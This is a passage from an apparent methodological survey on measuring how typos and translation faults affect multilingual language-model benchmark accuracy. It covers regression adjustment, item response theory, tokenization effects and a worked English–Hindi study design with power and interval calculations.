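The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. For the same reason, the models in the 24-version study easily beat their random baseline.

The researchers selected the exam's easy questions for model failures, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. The variants are different questions rather than copies of the originals with noise added. The exam is therefore evidence that high accuracy can hide unreliable answers, but not that typos cause them.

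### How both sides can be right

The two studies report similar numbers but describe them differently. The models in the 24-version study had 95% to 97% accuracy on IMDB and were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews. The best models on Humanity's First Exam had 96% to 98% accuracy and were consistent on 80% to 92% of families. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe such figures as high robustness, while Kelly and colleagues describe them as a substantial lack of reliability. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare these results with those on harder tasks, and Kelly and colleagues compare them with the perfect consistency that people might expect on easy tasks.

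Part of the remaining disagreement is about which comparison matters. Accuracy predicts consistency well across tasks of very different difficulty, but models with similar accuracy on the same task can still differ greatly in consistency, as the two gpt-oss models and the two Qwen models do.

The kind of noise also matters. Paraphrasing, one of the changes in the 24-version study, barely affected most of the models in *Brittlebench*, whereas typos lowered the accuracy of all eight. A model that knows a subject well can probably recognise a question in any normal wording, but reading misspelled words may require a different ability. So the finding that robustness follows accuracy may not extend to typos.

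Testing one model in two languages is more like comparing an easy dataset with a hard one than comparing two models. Answers are therefore likely to be less stable in the language with lower accuracy. The useful question is whether typos do more harm in that language than expected from its lower accuracy.

### Adjusting for accuracy by regression

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this kind of question in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They compared 204 image-recognition models on a standard test and on harder ones, such as a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original set.

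They give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the harder test but loses far more. To judge them fairly, one needs to know how ordinary models with the same starting accuracy perform. The method has three steps:

1. Convert both accuracies of every ordinary model to log-odds and fit a straight line through them.
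2. Use the line to predict a model's accuracy on the harder test from its accuracy on the standard one.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy. The result is the model's effective robustness.

Suppose ordinary models that start at 80% accuracy fall to 66%, and those that start at 90% fall to 78%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +9 points, and the second has −2 points.

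On the new photographs, the line fitted the 78 ordinary models almost perfectly. Most methods meant to make models more robust left them close to the line, so any gains on the harder test came from higher overall accuracy. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, but these were only about 1 to 2 points above the line.

A model can also rise above the line by becoming less accurate. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But where Taori and colleagues could compare a model with its ordinary version, this training lowered accuracy on the harder frames by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore report this change, which they call relative robustness, alongside effective robustness. BLOOM's apparent gain from training on noisy text is similar, because it came mostly from a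 lower score on clean text.

### When the adjustment removes a real effect

Applied to languages, the method would compare a model's accuracy on damaged Hindi with what one would expect from its clean accuracy in Hindi. The difficulty is where that expectation comes from. The XNLI results with Wikipedia errors include two cases with almost the same clean accuracy:

| Model and language | Clean | Damaged | Absolute loss |
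|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-13B, Hindi | 84.33 | 79.22 | 5.11 |
| mT5 with 580 million parameters, English | 84.45 | 74.25 | 10.20 |
| mT5-13B, English | 91.28 | 86.03 | 5.25 |

At a clean accuracy of 84%, the loss in English is twice the loss in Hindi. A regression based on English results would therefore make mT5-13B look very robust in Hindi, although the model loses almost the same number of points in both languages. The English text had more typos, but dividing the loss by the typo rate removes only part of the gap.

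The two models being compared also differ in size by a factor of 22. If larger models handle damaged text better in every language, an advantage due to model size will appear in the regression as an effect of Hindi. Comparing items with similar margins within the same model avoids this problem.

Adjusting for accuracy can also hide brittleness completely. Suppose a tokenizer splits the words of some languages into many small pieces, which lowers clean accuracy and makes typos more harmful. In an invented example, typos reduce a model's accuracy from 85% to 81% in English and from 75% to 67% in each of the affected languages. A line fitted to these results predicts an 8-point loss at 75% clean accuracy, so none of the languages looks unusually fragile. But if a better tokenizer would cut that loss to 5 points, then 3 of the 4 extra points lost relative to English were real brittleness that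 the adjustment removed.

Whether to adjust therefore depends on why clean accuracy is lower. If the translated test has harder questions or a faulty answer key, the adjustment removes a distortion. If the cause also makes damaged text harder to read, as with the tokenizer, the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Both kinds of cause are likely in practice, so it is best to publish the loss with and without the adjustment.

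Chance variation creates a further problem when researchers regress loss on clean accuracy, because the clean score is part of both. Suppose a model's true scores in two languages are 80% on clean text and 75% on damaged text, but chance raises one language's clean score to 82%. Its loss then grows from 5 points to 7, so higher accuracy seems to cause fragility. A second run on the clean text also solves this problem, if researchers use one run to predict the loss and the other to calculate it.

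## The same questions in many languages: what translated tests control and what they miss

A model may score lower in one language because the test in that language has harder questions. Researchers try to rule this out with a parallel test set, which has the same questions translated into several languages. This works only if the translations are good, and even with perfect translations, one language can still be harder for the model than another.

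### Belebele: 900 questions in 115 languages

Belebele, one of the tests to which Zhao and colleagues added typos, is among the more carefully made parallel test sets. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (*The Belebele Benchmark*, 2023) started with 488 short passages from Flores200, a collection of news, travel and children's texts that translators had already put into about 200 languages. Writers then composed four-option questions about the English passages. The questions require careful reading but no outside knowledge. A program that used only which words appeared, not their order, scored 28%, just above the 25% expected from guessing.

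Translators fluent in English translated the questions and options without machine translation, and a second person checked each translation. The translators had the translated passage in front of them, so that each question would match its wording. The test covers 115 languages, seven of them in two scripts.

Because the items match, every language has the same topics, number of options and chance level. No language can look robust because it has an easier mix of tasks, as Greek may have done in the MulTypo study. Researchers can also compare the English and Hindi versions of a single item. However, 412 of the passages have two questions each, and both questions share any typos in the passage. Researchers should therefore treat the 488 passages, not the 900 questions, as independent when they calculate standard errors.

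The same questions can still be harder for a model in some languages than in others. In the original tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an old model trained mostly on English, scored 90.9% in English and averaged 47.7% in the other languages. Those scores are 66 and 23 points above chance. Typos can therefore lower its accuracy much less outside English before it reaches chance, and more of its correct answers there are probably lucky guesses.

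Bandarkar and colleagues write that Belebele "poses an equivalent challenge in all languages", but they tested people only in English. Four of the researchers answered about 30 questions each and got 97.6% right. They also warn that the unnatural style of some translations may change the task, so scores in other languages may not be directly comparable with English ones.

### Clean text that already has errors

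The passages themselves are not always well translated. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had native speakers recheck 50 sentences in each of four languages from FLORES+, the current version of Flores200. They found 34 fully correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and only one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one Japanese translation, a politician described in English as "more style than substance" became one who looked better in photographs than in person.

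Each language had only one checker, and many of the complaints were about style, so these counts don't show how many sentences would mislead a reader. But the South Azerbaijani result is a particular problem for noise benchmarks, because 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors. If the clean version of a test already has this many, a test with added typos compares text that has some errors with text that has more, and the measured loss leaves out the harm from the original errors.

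Translation quality can also differ between languages by design. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) presents the MMLU exam questions in 42 languages. Professional translators worked on 14 of them and community contributors on 11, while 16 rely on machine translation. A difference in loss between two of these languages may therefore partly reflect how the questions were translated.

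Global-MMLU also tests knowledge, whereas Belebele provides the relevant facts in the passage. Annotators judged that 28% of a sample of 2,850 questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, most often a Western one. A question about American law has the same content in Swahili, but a model has probably read much less about American law in Swahili than in English.

Some translation errors make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when a program translates a question and its answer options separately, grammatical gender can give away the right option. A model can then answer without understanding much of the question, so typos in the question would hardly lower its score, and it would look robust in that language only because the translation is faulty.

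### How translation errors lower clean scores

XNLI, which both the Wikipedia study and the MulTypo study used, has well-documented faults. Its labels come from the English original, on the assumption that translation preserves the relation between the two sentences in each item. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to label 200 items each in English, Hindi and Urdu. The new labels matched XNLI's for 90.5% of items in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. In one Urdu item, the translation had changed "a pretty scary day" to a beautiful day, so it no longer contradicted "a relaxing day".

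The researchers also made new translations with Google Translate. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was higher on these than on the official human translations, rising from 77.2% to 82.1% in Hindi and from 74.0% to 81.8% in Urdu, but only from 83.5% to 85.3% in French. Its English accuracy was 89.3%, so the gap between English and Hindi shrank from 12.1 points to 7.2. Poor translation may explain about 40% of the original English–Hindi gap. However, machine translations tend to be more literal, which may also make them easier for a model trained on English examples.

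In the Wikipedia study, mT5-13B agreed with the official Hindi labels 84% of the time, far more often than the native speakers did, so the labelling results do not mean that a third of the Hindi items are unusable. The model may have learned patterns in the dataset during fine-tuning, or it may have inferred the original meaning from the parts that survived translation.

Scoring errors can distort comparisons between languages as much as translation errors can. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, the set of mathematics problems from the MulTypo study. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Its French score rose by 10 points once the scoring program accepted French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English. Together, the two changes reduced the gap between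 the languages from 17.6 points to 1.2.

Translation errors seem to distort comparisons between models less than comparisons between languages. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-translated tests in official EU languages. Translation errors were associated with accuracy about 6 to 8 points lower, even after adjusting for faults in the English original and for whether the model had solved the English version. But removing the estimated effect of these errors mainly changed the models' scores rather than their ranking, so a flawed translation can still be good enough to rank models.

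### How faulty items change the loss

An item that a model gets wrong on clean text and again on damaged text adds nothing to the loss. Suppose typos lower a model's accuracy on sound items from 90% to 80%, and 20% of the items in one language are faulty. If the model gets every faulty item wrong, its measured accuracy is

Clean: 0.8 × 90% = 72%

Damaged: 0.8 × 80% = 64%

The absolute loss is then 8 points instead of 10, so a worse test makes the model look more robust. The next table adds a case where the faulty items have four options and the model guesses.

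| | Sound items only | 20% faulty, always wrong | 20% faulty, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 72% | 77% |
| Damaged accuracy | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| Absolute loss | 10 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Relative loss | 11.1% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| Chance-corrected loss | 15.4% | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| Log-odds loss | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Items that are always scored as wrong don't affect relative loss, and items on which the model guesses don't affect chance-corrected loss. Either kind of item reduces log-odds loss by about half. Log-odds loss best fits the French results on narrow margins, but faulty items distort it most.

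Faulty test items weaken one of the clearer results for English and Hindi. On XNLI, mT5-13B had a log-odds loss of 0.53 in English and 0.34 in Hindi. If 7% of the Hindi items were faulty and the model's answers to them were always marked wrong, and no English items were faulty, the Hindi loss on the sound items would also be 0.53. Native speakers disagreed with the Hindi labels often enough that a difference this large is quite possible.

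In extreme cases, a translation defect can reduce scores to zero, so noise cannot lower them further. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports that such a defect caused scores of 0% in both Bengali and Chinese in one round of testing.

Other faults have less predictable effects. If a mistranslated question supports a different option from the one in the answer key, typos may lead the model to choose the keyed option by mistake. Faults can also increase the accuracy lost to typos, because a model that already has to correct for a translation error may handle typos less well. In one German problem from MGSM, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it.

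### Finding items that are harder in only one language

Low accuracy on a Swahili item doesn't show that the translation is faulty, because a model that is weak in Swahili will do worse on most Swahili items. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of whoever answers it. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is

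*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. In this invented example, a group of similar models has an ability of 2 in English and 1 in Swahili:

| Item | Difficulty in English | English accuracy | Expected Swahili accuracy | Actual Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| B | 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| C | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 20% |

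Accuracy on items A and B is roughly 20 points or more lower in Swahili, as expected from the models' lower ability in that language. Item C is much harder than expected. Its 20% accuracy in Swahili implies a difficulty of about 2.4, compared with 0.5 in English, so a translator should check it.

To compare abilities between two languages, researchers need some items that are equally hard in both, called anchors. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on MGSM and Global-MMLU. Of the remaining items, an average of 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in Global-MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. Swahili had the highest share of these items in Global-MMLU (69%) and tied with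 Telugu for the highest in MGSM (63%).

If none of the anchors shifted, these averages correspond to about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global-MMLU items. The true shares may be even lower, because the models came from a public leaderboard where many entries are variants of the same few base models. These variants probably make similar mistakes, so 100 models provide less evidence than the significance tests assume.

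A shift can also occur when the translation is good. A FLORES+ checker noted that Jinghpaw has no widely accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing, so even the best translation of a question about one may be hard to understand. The method also misses faults that affect every item equally. If all the translations are slightly clumsy, the models' estimated ability in that language falls and no item stands out. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which items to recheck.

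Some researchers instead assume that translation leaves an item's difficulty unchanged. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) builds this assumption into a Rasch model, so all differences in accuracy between languages count as differences in ability. This makes languages easy to compare, but it treats translation errors as weaknesses of the language model.

### Are some languages inherently harder to model?

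Even on a perfectly translated test, a model may do worse in one language than in another. Researchers disagree about whether this is partly due to the languages themselves.

Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, trained small models on the same European Parliament speeches in 21 languages. They measured how many bits each model needed to predict a text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. They divided each count by the length of the English version so that spelling conventions wouldn't affect the comparison.

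Languages with more inflection (more forms of each word) tended to be harder to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Finnish needed 1.05 bits per English character and English needed 0.85. Replacing every word with its dictionary form reduced these figures to 0.79 for Finnish and 0.83 for English, and the correlation disappeared.

A year later, much the same team failed to reproduce this result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, used better-tuned models and added Bible translations in 62 languages. They estimated an amount of content for each sentence and a difficulty for each language, much as the Rasch model separates the difficulty of test items from the ability of test takers. In the parliamentary speeches, the correlation between difficulty and inflection was only about 0.1.

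For models that read parts of words, the number of different word forms in the training text best predicted difficulty. But languages with more inflection also have more word forms, so Mielke and colleagues acknowledge that the original explanation, inflection, may still be right.

More recent work attributes most of the performance differences between languages to training data. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, compared languages such as Turkish, which build words from many distinct parts, with languages such as English, where one ending often has several functions. Among 1,989 small monolingual models, those for languages like Turkish predicted text less well, even with equal numbers of training tokens.

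The tokenizers did not clearly cause the gap. They split words at the boundaries between meaningful parts more often in the first group (66% of the time, compared with 53%). Texts in these languages had only 3.5% more tokens, and the number of tokens did not predict performance. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.

Giving each language an amount of training text with roughly equal content reduced the gap most. Some languages need more bytes than others to express the same thing, partly because of how computers store their scripts, so a gigabyte of Khmer contains much less information than a gigabyte of English. In models trained with this correction, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The groups still differed by 8% on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so word structure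 may still have a smaller effect.

The question is still open. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also concludes that much of the gap comes from how developers split words and allocate vocabulary and data. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that many earlier comparisons failed to separate several causes.

A parallel test set does not remove any of these causes, since they affect the model and not the questions. Some of them, such as a shortage of training text, may also make the model more brittle.

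### The same damage costs readers different amounts

Equal damage can also remove more meaning in one language than in another. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, tested people fluent in both Hebrew and English, showing them sentences one word at a time in quick succession, with letters transposed in some words. The transpositions hardly affected reading in English but severely disrupted it in Hebrew. Because the same people read both languages, differences in general reading skill are unlikely to explain the result.

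The probable reason is that most Hebrew words contain a root of about three consonants, and ordinary Hebrew spelling omits most vowels. Many words therefore differ only in the order of the same few letters. For example, the letters of קשר (knot) also spell שקר (lie) and קרש (board). Velan and Frost later found, in *Words with and without internal structure* (2011), that Hebrew readers tolerate transposed letters in words without such a root much as English readers do in English words.

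MulTypo includes Hebrew, and transpositions make up 28% of the edits it selects. If a model loses more accuracy in Hebrew than in English at the same typo rate, fluent readers might too. But we can't predict the size of the model's loss from the experiment, because models process tokens instead of letters, and readers with more time would probably recover more of the damaged words.

### Restoring the damaged text

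To find out how much meaning typos remove, researchers can ask native readers to restore the text. The readers see only the damaged item, including any answer options, and type what they think the original said. The model then answers the clean, restored and damaged versions, and the loss splits into two parts:

Lost meaning = clean accuracy − restored accuracy

Misreading by the model = restored accuracy − damaged accuracy

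In this invented example, the model loses more in language B, but not because it reads damaged text less well there:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Restored accuracy | 79% | 76% |
| Damaged accuracy | 75% | 72% |
| Lost meaning | 1 point | 4 points |
| Misreading by the model | 4 points | 4 points |
| Total loss | 5 points | 8 points |

The readers should also retype some clean items without knowing which are clean. This shows whether they introduce mistakes or improve clumsy translations, either of which would change the restored score. The readers also need similar skill and time in each language. The split is still approximate, because a model may recover some words that the readers cannot, for instance if the test question was in its training data.

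Running a spelling corrector before the model takes far fewer resources. Yu and colleagues used one, LanguageTool, on their French questions. Combining it with an adjustment to the models' confidence improved the predicted probabilities more than either did alone.

However, a corrector gives clear evidence only when it works. If accuracy recovers, the damaged text still contained the necessary information and the model had failed to use it. If it doesn't, either the meaning is gone or the corrector is poor. For example, correction software barely helped with the retyped Chinese reading questions, but this doesn't show that the errors had destroyed their meaning.

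Correctors are also likely to be better in some languages than in others. If the English corrector is good and the Bengali one is weak, typos will seem to destroy more meaning in Bengali even if they don't. Researchers should run the corrector on the clean text too, because it may change names and rare words that were already correct.

### Measuring how typos split words

Token fragmentation, the splitting of words into small pieces, is easy to measure. Researchers run each model's own tokenizer on the clean and damaged versions of every item and count the tokens. These are invented counts for one question and its translation:

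| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the clean question | 25 | 60 |
| Tokens after two typos | 28 | 62 |
| Extra tokens per typo | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Increase in tokens | 12% | 3% |

The Hindi question starts out far more fragmented, but typos add less fragmentation because words already in small pieces have less left to split. Reporting only the clean counts would make fragmentation look like a bigger problem in Hindi, and reporting only the increase would make it look like a smaller one.

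For parallel test sets, tokens per item are a better basis for comparison than tokens per word, since translations of an item differ in their number of words. It also helps to report the share of original tokens that remain after noise is added, because a typo can change the tokens without changing how many there are. For example, turning "form" into "from" may replace one token with another.

It is usually better to report fragmentation as a possible cause of a larger loss than to adjust for it. Adjusting for fragmentation, like adjusting for clean accuracy, can hide brittleness that comes from the tokenizer. Adjusting makes sense only for a narrower question, such as whether the model would still be more fragile in Hindi with a better tokenizer.

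Even then, a statistical adjustment may remove too much. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) notes that how a tokenizer splits a language is closely tied to the structure of its words. Adjusting for fragmentation would therefore also remove some of the effects of long words and rich inflection. With only eight or twelve languages, fragmentation is also hard to separate from other causes, such as a shortage of training text.

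An experiment within each language would be more informative. Researchers could use the method of Jain and colleagues to split the words of clean Hindi questions as finely as typos do, without changing any letters. If accuracy hardly fell, the harm from typos would come mainly from the wrong letters, not the splitting.

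## A comparison of two languages designed from start to finish

A single study can combine most of these controls. The design below compares English and Hindi, whose ranking in the Wikipedia study depended on the model and sometimes on the measure of loss. The design's flip rates, losses and prices are invented for illustration. Researchers can replace them with figures from a pilot and repeat the calculations.

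### The question and the languages

The study tests whether one model loses more accuracy in Hindi than in English when the same questions contain the same number of typos and, if so, whether brittleness is the reason. It therefore equalises the damage across the two languages instead of imitating real users' error rates.

Before collecting any data, the researchers decide the smallest difference that would matter, here 2 percentage points. They also decide whether their conclusion should cover only the questions in the test or all questions of that kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. It is the right target here because the study is meant to draw a conclusion about Hindi, not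 just about a few thousand particular questions.

A comparison of two languages can only support a conclusion about those two. To test whether models handle typos worse in non-Latin scripts, researchers would need many languages written in Latin script and many written in other scripts. Adding test items makes the estimated loss in each language more precise, but a study of eight languages still has only eight data points for comparing scripts.

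### Tasks that both languages share

The study uses four tasks with about 900 items each, all available in both languages: reading comprehension from Belebele, exam questions from Global-MMLU, sentence pairs from XNLI, and a new Hindi translation of 900 GSM8K problems. Native speakers check every question and answer key before anyone adds typos. If either version of an item is faulty, the researchers drop it from both languages.

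A pilot with 100 items per task shows whether the model's clean accuracy is far enough from chance and from 100%, and provides flip rates for planning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a small pilot can also predict which design changes would improve precision most.

### Typo types and rates

The researchers use the four common edits and draw the sequence of typo types once for each item, so that the English and Hindi versions receive the same mixture. They add no typos to numbers, answer options or instructions, and they write the instructions in the language of the question.

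The comparison uses two levels of damage, one typo for every twenty words of the English version and one for every ten. These levels are close to the error rates of native students and of people writing informally or in a second language. The heavy version keeps the typos of the light one.

The Hindi version receives the same number of typos as the English version, even if it is longer. An XNLI item with 27 words in English and 31 in Hindi would receive 2.7 typos on average in both languages, which damages 10% of the English words and 8.7% of the Hindi words. This slightly favours Hindi, so if Hindi still loses more accuracy, the choice of unit cannot be the reason.

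The program creates three independent sets of typos, or draws, for each item and level. It also counts the typos in the finished text.

### Clean reruns and the measure of loss

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each option, which removes the randomness of sampling. On mathematics, the model has to write out a solution, so they sample its answers at its usual temperature.

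Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but can increase the variance between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%. This removes the randomness within items but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

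The model answers the clean text twice, which measures how many answers change without typos. For the multiple-choice questions, the second run includes a harmless extra space.

The researchers use absolute loss as the main measure because they have defined, in percentage points, what difference matters. They also calculate the log-odds loss, corrected for chance. If the two measures rank the languages differently, the researchers report that the order depends on the scale.

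### How precise the losses are

Suppose that typos turn 8% of all items from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so the loss is 5 points. With 900 items, its standard error is

√((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 900) ≈ 1.1 points

If Hindi has the same flip rates and the two losses are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √2 × 1.09 ≈ 3.0 points

Losses of 5 points in English and 7 in Hindi would therefore not show whether the languages really differ. The table shows how the margin depends on the number of items.

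| Items per language | Standard error of one loss | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.2 points | ±11.7 points |
| 250 | 2.1 points | ±5.7 points |
| 900 | 1.1 points | ±3.0 points |
| 3,600 | 0.5 points | ±1.5 points |

The second row has 250 items, the same number that MGSM has in each language. With MGSM alone, one language could lose twice as much accuracy as another and the difference might still be due to chance.

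To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the study needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1075 / 0.02² ≈ 4,200 items per language

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection, and 0.1075 is the variance of the loss on a single item (0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²). Miller uses a similar formula to compare two models on clean text and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions. Detecting a 3-point difference between two losses takes about 1,900, nearly twice as many, because each loss has its own sampling error.

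Stronger models need even larger tests. If typos change only 2% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point, and the difference between languages may be only half a point. Detecting that difference would take about 19,000 items per language. For such models, using harder questions or measuring the probability they assign to the right answer is more practical than adding more items of the same kind.

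### What parallel items and repeated draws add

Averaging over several draws reduces the error from where the typos happen to fall but leaves the error from the choice of questions.

The flip rates above could arise in the following way. Typos flip 16% of items from right to wrong in half of the draws, flip another 6% from wrong to right in half of the draws, and never affect the rest. The variance of the loss then has two parts:

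Between items: 0.22 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0525

Between draws of the same item: 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.055

With three draws, the variance between draws falls to a third, and the standard error with 900 items falls from 1.09 points to 0.89. With unlimited draws, it would still be 0.76.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made a similar division when comparing models on clean text. Randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers made comparisons much more precise. The pilot should test whether the same holds for typo draws.

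Parallel items help in a different way. If a question is easy to spoil in English, its translation may be easy to spoil in Hindi, and this shared part cancels out when the researchers subtract one loss from the other. For each item, they calculate

*d* = (English clean − English damaged) − (Hindi clean − Hindi damaged)

The average of *d* is the difference between the losses, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by the square root of the number of items. In the next table, the items' average losses over all possible draws have a correlation of 0.3 between the two languages.

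| Design | Items per language needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| One draw, different questions in each language | 4,200 |
| Three draws, different questions | 2,800 |
| Three draws, parallel questions | 2,200 |
| Unlimited draws, parallel questions | 1,400 |

The four tasks together have 3,600 items, which is more than enough with three draws. The margin of error for the difference would be about ±1.1 points. Belebele alone has 900 items, which would be too few even with unlimited draws.

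Neither method corrects an error that affects a whole language. If the Hindi translations are clumsy, or the program makes more damaging typos in Hindi, adding draws and items will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

### Calculating the intervals

The formulas above treat items as independent, but most Belebele passages have two questions. If the losses on both questions about a passage always matched, the standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 1.1. Miller found larger effects on clean text. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

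Translations of the same question are also related. When Miller accounted for this on MGSM by grouping the translations of each problem, his standard error for the average over all languages nearly doubled. But the same grouping usually shrinks the standard error for a difference between languages, because the variation that translations share cancels out.

The bootstrap accounts for both kinds of grouping. For Belebele, a program draws 488 passages at random from the 488 in the test, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn passage keeps its questions in both languages, with all their clean and damaged answers. The program does the same for the other tasks, calculates the difference between the losses, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Yu and colleagues used this method for their French test, resampling groups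 of questions that shared a source.

The bootstrap is a poor choice for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and checked how often intervals contained the true accuracy. Ordinary 95% intervals, which add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For comparing two scores on the same items, the paper recommends a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account.

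Later work suggests a simpler method, the Bonett–Price interval. It adds two imaginary items, one flipped in each direction, then uses the ordinary formula. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many kinds of interval on samples of up to 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap interval was wide enough, even with 100 items. The Bonett–Price interval had a better worst case than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and was much faster.

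Suppose that 5 of 60 items flip from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The ordinary interval for the loss is 5.0 ± 8.5 points, and the Bonett–Price interval is 4.8 ± 9.4. Both include zero, so a test of this size cannot show that typos do harm. It could detect a difference between two languages only if that difference were enormous.

### A mixed-effects model

The bootstrap gives an interval for the difference in percentage points. A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the difference in log-odds and uses all levels of damage at once:

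log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁*H* + β₂*R* + β₃*HR* + *u* + *v* + *wR*

*H* is 1 for Hindi and 0 for English. *R* is the number of typos per ten words of the English version, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1. The coefficients have the following meanings:

- β₀ is the log-odds of a right answer on clean English text.
- β₁ is the difference between clean Hindi and clean English, which is language difficulty.
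- β₂ is the effect of typos in English.
- β₃, the interaction, is the additional effect of typos in Hindi.

The last three terms are random effects, which vary between items and average zero. The term *u* is an item's difficulty in both languages, *v* is the extra difficulty of one language version, and *w* is how much more typos harm that version than others. Without *w*, the analysis would treat answers to the same damaged item as more independent than they are, and β₃ would look too precise. Related questions, such as those on the same Belebele passage, need another random effect.

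The interaction can be used to answer the study's question only on the log-odds scale. The next table gives accuracies for an item of average difficulty, with β₀ = 2, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = −0.3.

| | Clean | One typo per ten words | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.1% | 84.6% | 3.5 points |
| Hindi, β₃ = 0 | 73.1% | 66.8% | 6.3 points |
| Hindi, β₃ = −0.15 | 73.1% | 63.4% | 9.7 points |

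If there is no interaction (β₃ = 0), typos cut the odds of a correct answer by 26% in both languages, but accuracy falls by almost twice as many percentage points in Hindi. If β₃ is −0.15, typos cut the odds in Hindi by 36%, and Hindi loses more in both odds and accuracy.

To test the interaction, the researchers fit the statistical model with and without β₃ and check whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) uses this test to study ways of combining several model calls. On programming problems, the effect of the method depended on the language model (*p* < 0.0001), with no sign that it depended on the difficulty of the problem (*p* = 0.69).

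NIST recommends mixed models partly because they often give narrower intervals, though they require more assumptions. One of those assumptions is a problem here because it allows predicted accuracy to fall below chance. The researchers should therefore also fit a version with a floor at chance, and compare the predicted accuracy losses, in points, with the actual ones.

### Correcting for many comparisons

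A study with one model, two languages and one main outcome needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Eight languages form 28 pairs, and testing each pair with four typo types at three rates gives 336 comparisons. About 17 of these would be significant at the 5% level even if all the languages were equally robust.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest of 28 *p*-values with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied it to the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs, although each of the three would probably have been significant if tested alone.

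With the correction, a study needs about twice as many items to detect a given difference at the strictest of the 28 thresholds. It is therefore better to choose a few main comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does this and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

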